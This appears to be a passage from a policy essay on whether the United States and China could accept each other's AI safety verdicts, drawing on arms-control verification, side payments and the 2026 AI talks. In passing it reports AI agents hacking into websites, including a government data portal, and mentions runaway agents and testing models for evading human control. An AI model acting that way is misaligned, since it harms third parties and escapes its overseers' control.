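The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with missiles, and they solved it by inspecting each other rather than accepting each other's findings. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases and updated it every six months. Inspectors visited the bases to check the lists and watched the other side destroy its missiles. For 13 years they could also make short-notice visits,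 up to 20 a year at first.

American inspectors even lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and watched its gate around the clock. The factory had made one of the banned missiles and still made a permitted one with a similar-looking stage. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

Inspectors used the lists to know where to go, but each government reached its own conclusion about whether the other was complying. In medicines regulation, this would be called reliance rather than recognition. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

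In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment to address a disagreement over how to measure the yield of underground nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited the tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because it doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

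The Americans preferred to measure the yield with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The Soviet side favoured seismic measurements. A protocol signed in 1990 allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after the two sides signed it.

Two AI institutes could likewise test the same model and compare results. However, the superpowers had already agreed on what to measure and what the limit was, and nobody has a comparable number for how dangerous an AI project is. The nearest equivalent is a cap on the computation used in training. Inspectors could check compliance with a cap by monitoring chips and data centres, without judging whether a model is safe. If the aim is mutual restraint, a limit that outsiders can measure is therefore better than a promise to trust each other's judgment.

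### Keeping the rival's testers out

If rivals recognize each other's safety approvals, a model can be evaluated in its home country, and foreign evaluators don't need access to its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Recognition also protects the developer's training methods. Both countries would benefit, although the one in the lead has more to protect.

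Mutual recognition would protect laboratories' secrets better than a treaty that lets foreign testers in, but the United States and China already keep their laboratories closed to each other without any agreement. Secrecy therefore isn't a reason to sign one, though it could lead a government that had already decided to sign something to prefer recognition over joint testing.

The same secrecy makes the verdict harder to believe. In the earlier example, four in every 100 projects were dangerous, and the home institute caught half of them. That leaves two dangerous projects among the 98 that pass, so a pass lowers the chance of danger from 4% to about 2%. If the institute passed everything, the chance would stay at 4%. A rival that thought the institute was equally likely to be honest or to pass everything would put the chance at about 3%.

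Better tests help little because the rival can't tell whether the institute applied them. If an honest institute caught 90% of dangerous projects, an honest pass would lower the chance that a project is dangerous to about 0.4%, but the rival would still have to put it at about 2.2%.

A few years of experience wouldn't show whether a rival's institute could be trusted either. With four projects a year, an honest institute that caught half the dangerous ones would stop a project only about once every 12 years. Until then, its record would be identical to that of an institute that approved everything. The FDA could check a French inspectorate much faster by observing its inspectors at work in a factory, but an AI rival that cares about secrecy is trying to prevent that kind of observation.

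Arms control offers a partial solution, which is to let inspectors measure one thing while the host hides the rest. At Votkinsk the Americans could X-ray part of a missile inside its container to confirm that it was the permitted type. The 1990 protocol let the country conducting a nuclear test use devices that kept the inspectors' cables from picking up details of the bomb's design. For AI, inspectors might check how much computation a data centre had used, or put agreed questions to a model on a sealed machine that released only the scores. They would learn less than by studying the model's inner workings, and could miss a dangerous ability. But they would have some evidence of their own, and the developer would not have to hand over the weights.

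### Accidents that begin abroad

Each country has an interest in the safety of the other's AI because an accident may spread across borders. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. Safer projects in either country would protect people in the other, as well as people in countries that signed no agreement.

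Accepting the rival's verdicts would add little to this protection. If a Chinese institute stops a dangerous project, Americans are safer whether or not their government has agreed to accept the institute's decisions. Recognition would also remove the repeat test that might catch the institute's mistakes. The more a country stands to suffer from its rival's accidents, the more reason it has to run its own tests. Recognition would help only if China would otherwise refuse to test its projects, or to test them carefully.

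An accident can also start a conflict if the victim mistakes it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that AI agents loose in the other's infrastructure were not part of a deliberate operation. A hotline would help, and the two countries could use one without accepting each other's safety verdicts.

The two militaries already discuss other kinds of accidents. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. Progress can be slow even in these talks. The militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but officials in the US administration disagree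 about it.

### Paying the rival to agree

A state that would lose from an agreement might still sign it if the other side paid enough. Both could be better off, since the paying side would get the restraint it wanted.

The obvious gain for China would be access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the best that Chinese companies can buy under licence. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Beijing badly wants to prevent more such controls, according to Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. An editorial in the state-run China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*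 (2026), accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

Chips are an awkward thing for the United States to offer China because they would help China train stronger models, increasing the danger the United States wants to reduce. The United States also couldn't take them back if China broke the agreement. Rented computing power would be safer, since the owner can cut it off and see roughly how much a customer uses, but the November rules restrict this option too. The H200 may also be worth less to China than it once was. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own chips.

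China could also offer concessions. In 2026 it had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. Extending the suspension would benefit American manufacturers and, unlike chips, wouldn't help anyone train a larger model.

A share of the profits or medical advances from AI would also be safer than chips. But these benefits might arrive years after the recipient had agreed to hold back, and by then the rival that promised them could be too far ahead for the recipient to enforce the promise.

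In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, opposes loosening chip controls in exchange for Chinese cooperation on AI safety. He thinks AI safety is a changing problem that requires a sustained desire to solve it, and that a government making a half-hearted concession won't have that desire. If Chinese officials want only looser chip controls from the talks, he thinks the United States should walk away.

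This objection is strong against paying for verdicts, but weaker against paying for acts that the payer can observe. In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. International inspectors monitored the facilities, and the freeze held there for eight years. It collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a separate, secret effort to enrich uranium. A payment might similarly persuade a government to shut down a known data centre or admit inspectors, but it can't make an institute test carefully if no outsider can check.

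### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said the first talks were held in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the AI talks.

| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Outcome on AI |
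|---|---|---|
| May | Summit in Beijing | Agreement to set up a dialogue |
| September | Trade consultations in the United States | First talks |
| 23 to 25 September | Xi's state visit to Washington | Agreement on a channel for reporting incidents and on another round in November |
| 19 November | Summit in Shenzhen | Understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions |
| 27 November | Date reported for the next round | No public confirmation by 3 December that it took place |

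Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency, says the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House described the September outcome similarly, though it called the technology "super intelligence". Neither account mentions accepting safety verdicts or limiting development.

It is unclear whether the November round happened. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced afterwards that it took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that discussion as the promised exchange.

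Washington mainly wanted a way to communicate in an emergency. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that in September Bessent described plans for a hotline and a common understanding of risks such as runaway agents. By November he also wanted to exchange testing methods. Trump has been less enthusiastic about regulation. In Shenzhen he said AI needed watching, but he has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

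Official Chinese statements have been just as general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet linked to Chinese state media, suggested more specific topics for the November talks. It wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also wanted rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and consequences for failing to report. Third, it proposed giving other countries a greater voice.

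Economic officials led these talks, but the subjects had little to do with selling AI. Their lead is therefore weaker evidence of a trade motive than it would be in the history of aviation or medicines, since the trade consultations may simply have been the channel that was working. Their involvement makes side payments easier to arrange, because the same people negotiate over tariffs and export controls. It also makes AI safety harder to keep out of that bargaining, where Sheehan thinks it doesn't belong.

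The two sides have put little in writing so far, and their understanding on military AI is an example. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation, but VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. For now each side has only the other's word, which is weaker than a safety verdict because no institute has examined anything.

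### Safety in parallel, or a bargain?

Sheehan argues that a mutually binding agreement is probably impossible now, but that both countries can make progress without one. His "AI safety in parallel" resembles the parallel action that Brookings favours, with each government reducing the risks of its own AI for its own security. Even the best scientists in either country don't yet know how to keep increasingly powerful systems safe, so he thinks it matters more that both countries get better at this than that they follow the same rules.

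In talks, the two sides could share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Such exchanges are delicate because knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it. Sheehan would weigh how much each technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability, so one that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

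Each side would also learn from talks what the other is doing. Without any information, leaders will assume that their rival is neglecting safety to win the race and may feel pressure to do the same. Sheehan thinks American officials can often tell from a detailed conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. He doesn't expect them to take Chinese assurances on trust, and he accepts that serious thought doesn't guarantee action.

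His approach works best for dangers that mainly threaten the country that creates them, and less well when much of the damage would fall abroad. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, half of it in each country, and a precaution by either country would lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $500 million to the country that takes it and $500 million to its rival. If it costs $700 million, neither government will take it alone. If both take it, each pays $700 million and gains $1 billion, a net gain of $300 million. Only a reciprocal promise produces that gain, and each side would need some way to check that the other had kept it.

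Others would set a more ambitious agenda for the two sides than Sheehan would. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that they should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Yuyuan Tantian found people involved in the contacts more optimistic than they had been a few months earlier. One of them, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, thought his state could act before the federal government and build some of the trust and institutions that others would need. California can regulate its own developers but can't sign a treaty with China, so this would be closer to parallel safety measures than to a bargain.

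The INF Treaty gives the optimists some support. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, and four years later their government signed a treaty with more intrusive inspections than it had accepted before. An expert in 1983 would have had good reasons to call such a treaty very unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely today, although he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes the president more willing to talk.

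But the missile treaty required the two governments to give up less than a limit on frontier AI would. Both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so each could still deter the other. The Soviet Union could therefore destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did without losing its deterrent. Neither AI power has a comparable reserve if it stops its best project and the other cheats.

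### Joint tests and international verdicts

If the two governments did want a binding check on each other's projects, they would have two main alternatives to recognition. Their institutes could test each project jointly and let it continue only if both approved. Or the governments could give the decision to an international body, such as a panel of one American, one Chinese and one neutral institute that decides by majority.

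The table compares the three arrangements for 100 projects, four of them dangerous. Each institute catches half of the dangerous projects and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones, and the institutes make their mistakes independently. The numbers are invented and rounded.

| | Home institute decides (recognition) | Both institutes must approve | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects that continue, if all institutes are honest | 2 | 1 | 2 |
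| The same, if the home institute passes everything | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe projects stopped, if all institutes are honest | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| The same, if the rival's institute refuses everything | 5 | 96 | 9 |

Recognition does worst if the home institute is lenient, which is what a rival would fear most. Joint approval catches the largest number of dangerous projects, but either side could use it to stop all of the other's work. The majority panel misses more of the dangerous projects than joint approval does, but neither a lenient home institute nor an obstructive rival can decide the outcome alone.

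A panel's main weakness is that it could expose a developer's methods to evaluators from three countries, because its members would need deep access to the most capable models to reach independent verdicts on them. Recognition reveals the least. Joint testing falls in between, although if the United States and China tested together, each would have to admit the foreign institute it most wants to keep out.

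Great powers have accepted international inspectors before. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile by 2017 and that the United States had done so by 2023. In 2018, however, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury that was not part of that declared stockpile. An international verdict on AI would also miss a project that a government hid, and so would the other two arrangements, because none of the three provides a way to find undeclared data centres.

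Joint testing could at least start with little risk. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with the models that CAISI tested. An American and a Chinese institute could test one of these models separately, with their own methods, and compare their results, much as the two sides did in 1988. The developer would reveal no new secrets. If the results differed, the institutes could find out why before either government had to rely on the other's tests.
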